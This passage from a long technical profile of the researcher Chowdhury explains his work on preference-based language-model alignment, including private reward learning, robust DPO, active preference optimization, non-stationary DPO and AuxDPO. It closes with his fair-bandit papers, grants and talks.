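$$1-2q = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{1-2q} = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

With a privacy budget of 1, the factor is about 2.16. The formula on the left depends only on the flip rate, so it applies whether a labeller reversed the answer for privacy or by mistake.

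The authors also proved that no locally private method can do much better when the features and weights are of moderate size. Their upper bound contains a further constant that grows exponentially with that size, and they left improving it to later work. A trusted central learner can do better because it adds noise once, to the loss as a whole, instead of to every label. Its extra error falls like $1/(\varepsilon n)$, against about $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{n})$ in the local model when the privacy budget is small. With 10,000 comparisons, the first is a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 artificial comparisons, the error was, as expected, lowest without privacy, higher with central privacy and highest with local privacy. The authors did not train a language model on the private rewards.

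### Robust DPO

Labellers also reverse preferences accidentally, through haste or misunderstanding. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, ICML 2024) applies the same correction to this problem, replacing $\ell$ in the corrected loss with the DPO loss. When $q = 0$, robust DPO is ordinary DPO. The paper cites both the 2013 work and the private reward paper, and Chowdhury thanks Zhou and Gaurav Sinha, a Microsoft colleague, for early discussions.

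Practitioners already had a remedy for noisy preferences. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, had proposed conservative DPO in 2023, which applies label smoothing. It minimizes

$$(1-q)\,\ell(\text{recorded}) + q\,\ell(\text{reversed}).$$

Label smoothing differs from the corrected loss only in its scaling and one sign, but it adds to the bias that the flips have caused. Averaged over the flips, it puts a weight of $2q(1-q)$ on the false label. At a flip rate of 0.4, that weight is 0.48, compared with 0.40 for ordinary DPO on the same data. Smoothing can still limit overfitting, because it makes the model less confident in each record.

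The gradients, which determine how far each record moves the model, differ in the same way. At the start of training, DPO gives every record a weight of 0.5. With $q = 0.4$, label smoothing reduces this to 0.1 and robust DPO raises it to 2.5. A wrong label therefore moves the model further in the wrong direction under robust DPO. But 60 per cent of the labels are right, so robust DPO's net push towards the true preference is $0.6 \times 2.5 - 0.4 \times 2.5 = 0.5$, the same as DPO's on clean data. On the noisy data, the net push is 0.1 for DPO and 0.02 for label smoothing.

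The main theorem limits how much reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy. For log-linear policies, in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed list of $d$ features, the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\beta(1-2q)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the DPO parameter, $\kappa$ is larger when the reference policy's responses cover the features poorly, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps that the policies can produce.

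The proof starts with the gradient of the corrected loss at the best policy's parameters. This gradient averages to zero, so with $n$ records it is only of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Before the division by $1-2q$, the loss curves upwards at a rate proportional to $1-2q$. Dividing the gradient bound by this curvature limits the distance to the minimum and produces the factor $1/(1-2q)$. The last step converts the error in the parameters into a difference between the two policies' response probabilities, and then into lost reward. Setting $q = 0$ gives a bound for ordinary DPO, which Chowdhury and his co-authors describe as the first.

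Because the error falls with the square root of $n$, matching the accuracy of DPO on clean data takes $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many records.

| Flip rate $q$ | Equivalent privacy budget | Error multiplied by | Data needed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.27 | 1.00 | 2.16 | 4.7 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 10 | 100 |

### The experiments

In the first test, a GPT-2-large model continued the opening words of IMDb film reviews, with the goal of producing positive reviews. A separate sentiment classifier gave the true reward, from 0 to 1. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs of continuations whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, reversed each preference with probability 0.4, and trained on 10,000 of these pairs.

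After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. On the noisy data, DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. The spread of the DPO scores suggests that about one review in eight still came out negative. The correction also helped in two-stage RLHF, where it raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94. Label smoothing raised it to 0.87, so it is not always harmful. The test favoured the method because the experimenters had created exactly the kind of noise that the theory assumes.

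The second test used Anthropic's dialogue data, which contains an unknown number of real errors. Chowdhury and his co-authors tried flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best. They then trained Llama-2-7b and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. Robust DPO improved the win rate by 51.20 per cent over the model before preference training, against 45.78 per cent for DPO and 39.16 per cent for label smoothing. This is better evidence about ordinary use than the first test, but the margin over DPO is modest and reported without error bars. They also chose the flip rate by testing robust DPO on part of the test set, then used the same value for label smoothing.

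### A known flip rate and good coverage

The theorem assumes that the learner knows $q$ and that $q$ is the same for every pair. Real error rates probably vary. Suppose a quarter of the prompts are medical questions on which labellers are wrong 40 per cent of the time, and the other labels are all correct. The average flip rate is 0.1. Correcting for 0.1 everywhere leaves the medical data with an effective flip rate of 37.5 per cent, only slightly below the original 40. On the other prompts the correction is too strong and trains the model to exaggerate preferences that the labels recorded correctly.

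The correction is also exact only on average, while a real dataset often contains each pair only once. For a single record, the corrected loss keeps falling without limit as the model becomes more certain of the label, whereas the DPO loss levels off at zero. The theorem avoids this problem by limiting the size of the policy's parameters, but a large network may be flexible enough to fit individual errors.

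The guarantee also requires coverage, meaning that the reference policy's responses must vary in every direction the features can describe. Otherwise, the data will contain no information about some of the weights. When training adjusts a whole neural network, the error bound includes a term that does not shrink as the data grows, so the guarantee is much stronger for the simplified policies than for the models in the experiments.

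### Later assessments and use

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) objected to the need for an explicit flip rate, which they considered resource-intensive to estimate and too simple for real noise. Their alternative, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to pairs whose labels are improbable under the current model. It also has a tuning parameter, but they report that a default value of 1 usually works. They compared the methods on the Anthropic data, using GPT-4 to judge the answers against the dataset's preferred responses.

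| Method | Pythia-2.8B, no added flips | Pythia-2.8B, 40% flipped | Llama-2-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.36 | 49.00 | 59.05 |
| Label smoothing | 51.46 | 45.68 | 53.52 |
| Robust DPO | 52.15 | 53.54 | 60.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 56.67 | 61.65 | 63.67 |

These win rates, in per cent, support Chowdhury's main comparison. Robust DPO beat DPO under heavy noise and beat label smoothing in every column, but without added flips it did worse than DPO on the smaller model. Dr. DPO came first throughout, though its inventors ran the test. Both robust methods scored higher with 40 per cent of the labels reversed than with none, Dr. DPO by five points. Corrupting the data should not improve a model, so differences of a few points in this table may be due to chance.

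Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, lists a "robust" loss for DPO. The user supplies the flip rate through a setting named for label smoothing, although robust DPO and label smoothing correct in opposite directions. EasyDeL, another training library, offers the same option. Both libraries use the ordinary DPO loss by default, so a developer has to select robust DPO and estimate how many of the labels are wrong.

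## IIT Kanpur since 2024: alignment, privacy and fairness

Chowdhury's group at Kanpur is called MILAP, short for Machine Intelligence, Learning, Automation, and Privacy. In mid-2026 it listed four doctoral students, who had all started in 2025, and five master's students, four of whom had graduated. According to IIT Kanpur, Chowdhury also developed CS 774, a course on differential privacy in machine learning.

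Two of the group's grants come from the Anusandhan National Research Foundation (ANRF), an Indian government funding body, and one of these runs until 2030.

| Source | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| IIT Kanpur | 2024–2026 | Initiation grant |
| Adobe Research | 2025 | Alignment of language models |
| ANRF, early career grant | 2025–2028 | Use of public data in private policy fine-tuning |
| Ministry of Education AI centre | 2025–2028 | Forecasting and predictive maintenance in the energy sector |
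| Honda R&D, Japan | 2025–2026 | Consultancy on reinforcement learning in autonomous machines |
| ANRF, advanced grant (MATRICS) | 2026–2030 | Includes work on fairness in machine learning |

Only the Adobe funding is specifically for alignment. The early career grant may contribute to alignment, since a language model is a policy, but the project's title mentions privacy and not alignment.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

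Robust DPO corrects errors in existing preference data. Developers also have to decide which responses to show labellers, whose time is expensive, and they usually pick the prompts at random. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) asked whether random selection is good enough. Chowdhury was still at Microsoft when they posted the paper, and the ECML-PKDD conference accepted it in 2025.

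They proved that choosing prompts at random can fail, using an artificial problem with two responses to every prompt. The reward is a weighted sum of two features. For all prompts but one, the better response differs from the worse one only in the first feature. For the exceptional prompt, the better response scores lower on the first feature and higher on the second, which has the larger weight. A learner that picks 100 prompts at random from 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance of missing the exceptional one. If it does, it has no evidence about the second feature, puts all the weight on the first, and gets the exceptional prompt wrong.

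This result depends on the paper's use of the worst case over all prompts to measure loss. The learner in the example is right about the other 9,999 prompts, so its average loss is one ten-thousandth of its worst-case loss. The example also works only if there are far more prompts than comparisons.

Active preference optimization (APO) chooses the prompt $x$ and the pair of responses $y, y'$ with the largest uncertainty,

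$$b_t(x,y,y') = \|\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\|_{H_t^{-1}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of features and the matrix $H_t$ summarizes the comparisons so far. The uncertainty is small if earlier comparisons involved similar differences in features. In the artificial problem, APO would select the exceptional prompt by its second comparison, because one ordinary prompt provides evidence about all the other ordinary prompts.

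The quantity $b_t$ serves the same purpose as $\sigma(x)$ in Chowdhury's kernel bandit algorithms. But those algorithms add the uncertainty to an estimate of the reward, because poor choices increase their regret. APO gives no bonus for a high estimated reward, since comparing two bad responses carries no extra penalty. The estimate affects its choices only through $H_t$, which gives less weight to past comparisons whose outcome was nearly certain.

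With $d$ features and $T$ comparisons, the worst-case loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt{sT}$, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. Here $s$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps. It is about 0.1 if gaps go up to 2, but only 0.00005 if they go up to 10, where labels are almost certain and so carry little information. The closest earlier method, from Viraj Mehta and colleagues in 2023, has a bound that grows like $1/s$ instead of $1/\sqrt{s}$. It also picks the second response at random. Das and colleagues object that a random response is usually so poor that the labeller's verdict is predictable.

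The experiments used a simpler version that selects batches from a fixed pool of response pairs. With GPT-2 and 5,000 pairs of film-review continuations, a reward model trained on 250 pairs selected by APO (5 per cent) was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs (40 per cent). A language model trained with 10 per cent of the data, selected by APO, won 60 per cent of comparisons against one trained with a random 40 per cent.

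The win rate was also 60 per cent on Anthropic's dialogue data, this time with equal amounts of data. For that test the experimenters built a training set in which more than half the pairs had nearly equal rewards, and they expected random selection to do badly on it. A reward model, not people, judged the answers. The main experiments in the 2024 version also compared APO only with random selection, so they show that choosing carefully helps but not that APO chooses better than other active methods. Many such methods now exist, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists ten papers on the problem, including the APO paper.

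### Preferences that change over time

A dataset collected over several years may contain preferences that people no longer hold, but DPO gives old and new records the same weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train a model for current preferences. Chowdhury worked on the paper with Ilija Bogunovic's group at University College London, and it appeared at ICML in 2025.

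Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), multiplies the loss on each record by $\gamma^k$, where $k$ is the record's age in time steps and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value in most of their experiments, a record loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

Suppose the data covers 100 steps with equal numbers of records, and every preference reverses after step 80. Under the current preferences, 80 per cent of the labels are wrong, so DPO learns the old preferences. NS-DPO gives the last 20 steps about 65 per cent of the total weight, so it learns the new ones. Robust DPO could not solve this problem, because it assumes that fewer than half the labels are wrong and that every label is equally likely to be wrong.

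The guarantee allows preferences to change gradually or suddenly, but limits the total change to a known amount $B$. For log-linear policies with $n$ records spread evenly over time, the lost reward is at most of order

$$d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}.$$

Halving this bound takes 16 times as many records, compared with four times at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate for fixed preferences. The extra records must also come from more time steps, during which preferences may change further. If preferences keep changing at a steady pace, $B$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound gets worse as data accumulates. The bound is useful only when change slows down or comes in occasional bursts.

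Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7b with simulated changes in preferences. In one experiment, answers to survey questions shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO ranked more than 60 per cent of test pairs correctly, while methods that ignored time were right on about 55 per cent. In other experiments, one reward model supplied the early labels and another the later ones. When the switch came late and affected most pairs, the gap between NS-DPO and the methods that ignored time reached 20 percentage points. Adding each record's date to the prompt, a simpler remedy, made little difference.

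Discounting throws away information when preferences are stable, yet NS-DPO did as well as DPO on data where preferences did not change. The experiments measured how accurately the model ranked existing responses, so they do not show whether it writes better answers. The method also needs a date on every record.

### DPO as a projection

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), Gopalan, Chowdhury and Debangshu Banerjee of HP AI Research showed that DPO can make a model worse even with unlimited, error-free data. Methods that improve the data, such as active selection and discounting, therefore cannot rule out this failure. Gopalan had presented the result in an April 2025 talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, and the paper was an oral presentation at ICLR 2026.

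The problem is that DPO assumes the model can represent the best policy exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt has ten billion possible two-token responses, which is more than the number of parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. Changing the probability of one response therefore changes the probabilities of others.

Every setting of the parameters gives an implicit reward function, and together these form a set $\mathcal{R}$ that is much smaller than the set of all reward functions. If the true reward function $r^*$ lies outside $\mathcal{R}$, the model is misspecified. Gopalan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, DPO finds the member of $\mathcal{R}$ that minimizes

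$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{r}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big),$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the data compares $y$ with $y'$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the preference probabilities under $r$ are from the true ones. They describe this as projecting $r^*$ onto $\mathcal{R}$. If $r^*$ is in the set, the minimum is zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise no member fits every pair, and the counts decide which pairs DPO fits well. Fitting a straight line to a curve has the same difficulty, because the slope depends on where most of the measurements are.

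### The three-response example

The paper's example has one prompt, three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter $a$:

$$\pi_a = \frac{1}{e^{a}+e^{-a}+1}\,\big(e^{a},\; e^{-a},\; 1\big).$$

Gopalan noted in the talk that this is a bandit problem with three options. The reference policy has $a = 0$, so each response has probability one third and the average reward is 2. The second response is best, so $a$ should be negative.

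With $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards are $a$, $-a$ and 0, up to a constant. Each pair of responses then requires a different value of $a$.

| Responses compared | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | Value of $a$ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | $2a$ | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | $-a$ | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | $a$ | 1 |

If nearly all the data compares responses 1 and 3, DPO makes $a$ positive. The labels correctly show that response 1 is better than response 3, but the policy can only favour response 1 by making response 2 less likely. At $a = 0.5$ the probabilities are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The average reward is

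$$0.51 \times 2 + 0.19 \times 3 + 0.31 \times 1 \approx 1.88,$$

which is lower than before training, and the policy now prefers the second-best response to the best.

With 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3, and 5 between every other pair, DPO settles at $a = 0.40$. With 10 comparisons for each pair, it settles at $a = -0.43$, and the average reward rises to 2.17. But balanced data can also lower the reward. If the reference policy has $a = 2$ instead of 0, the same balanced comparisons reduce the average reward from about 1.90 to 1.87. A developer would need to know the true rewards to work out which proportions are safe.

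Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot fail in this way. The reference policy has a penalty of zero, so any policy that beats it on the RLHF objective must have a higher average reward.

The example also limits Chowdhury's earlier guarantee for robust DPO. The policy is log-linear, as in that theorem, and the uniform reference policy covers all the responses, so the theorem has to assume that the true rewards match one of the available policies. Similarly, no single weight could fit all the rewards in the 2017 work on misspecified linear bandits. The 2025 paper does not cite that work, so any influence is undocumented.

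### How AuxDPO repairs the estimate

Near $a = 0$, a small increase in $a$ moves probability from response 2 to response 1 and leaves response 3 almost unchanged. The effect on the average reward therefore depends only on the rewards of responses 1 and 2. RLHF accounts for this, but DPO also tries to fit the comparisons that involve response 3, and $a$ is the only parameter it can adjust.

AuxDPO adds an extra variable $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response. These variables absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Without a restriction they could explain every label by themselves, and the policy would have no reason to change. So AuxDPO requires that

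$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0,$$

with the gradient taken at the reference policy. The condition means that adding $\delta$ to the rewards would not change the policy that RLHF finds, provided the policy stays close to the reference.

In the example, the condition makes the extra variables for responses 1 and 2 equal. They cancel in any comparison between those two responses, so only $a$ can explain the gap of −1, and it must be −0.5. The remaining variable takes care of response 3:

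$$(2, 3, 1) = (-0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0) + (2.5,\; 2.5,\; 1).$$

All three pairs now fit exactly, so the counts no longer matter, provided the data includes some comparisons of responses 1 and 2. The average reward rises to 2.20.

The general theorem is that AuxDPO comes as close as desired to the RLHF solution when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the model near the reference policy, where the approximation is accurate. In the example, with $\beta = 1$, the exact RLHF solution is about $a = -1$, with an average reward of 2.42, and AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far.

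For a language model, AuxDPO needs two extra variables per record, one for each response. It replaces the strict condition with a penalty, which it applies one batch at a time for large models. The extra variables are few compared with the model's parameters, but the gradients take up memory. When training an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

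### Results on language models

The main test used Llama3.1-8B and MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions with ten possible answers each. Gopalan and colleagues trained the model either on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on part of MMLU-Pro itself. They also tried two existing variants of DPO, called IPO and DPOP. The 2025 version reports these percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
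|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPOP | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

AuxDPO beats DPO by 12 points after training on other data and by 5 points after training on the same kind of questions. DPO made a small overall gain after training on other data, but its accuracy fell in some subjects, from 38 to 33 per cent in history and from 27 to 24 per cent in law. AuxDPO improved on the untrained model in both.

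Another set of tests measured how often each model gave the right response a higher score than a wrong one. AuxDPO did not always improve this accuracy the most. With the smaller Llama3.2-1B, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, IPO improved it by 14.58 per cent and AuxDPO by 12.52 per cent.

If misspecification explains DPO's weakness, AuxDPO should help when training can adjust only a few parameters. It did significantly better than DPO in runs that changed only the network's last block or a small add-on. But the experiments do not include two-stage RLHF, the method AuxDPO is meant to imitate, so they do not measure how much of the difference between DPO and RLHF it removes.

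*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also treats the equivalence of the two methods as dependent on an implicit assumption.

### Private and fair bandits

Chowdhury has continued to work on bandit problems at Kanpur. Two undergraduates, Dhruv Sarkar of IIT Kharagpur and Nishant Pandey of IIT Kanpur, led two papers with him that appeared at conferences in 2026. Both papers are about fairness between the people who receive the rewards.

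Ordinary regret depends only on the total reward, so good results for later patients in a trial can make up for very bad results for earlier ones. Nash regret replaces the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when rewards are unequal. If two patients have expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.3. If both have 0.5, both averages are 0.5.

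The AAAI paper combines this measure with differential privacy. Its algorithm keeps Nash regret within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate, in both the central and the local model, and can run without a preset number of participants. In the AISTATS paper, Chowdhury and the two students proved that fairness does not require a special algorithm. Trying all options equally for a period and then following the ordinary upper confidence bound rule is nearly optimal, including when rewards are sub-Gaussian. Earlier methods used special designs and assumed bounded, non-negative rewards.

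### Talks and public statements

In June 2024, Chowdhury spoke about robust DPO at a seminar run by the research institute RIKEN and the University of Tokyo. A month later he gave a talk on privacy in preference data at Bangalore Crypto Day, held at IISc. In December 2025 he received a Young Engineer Award from INAE and gave an invited talk on the alignment of language models at its annual convention. He appears to have given no interviews and made no public statements about AI risk or governance.
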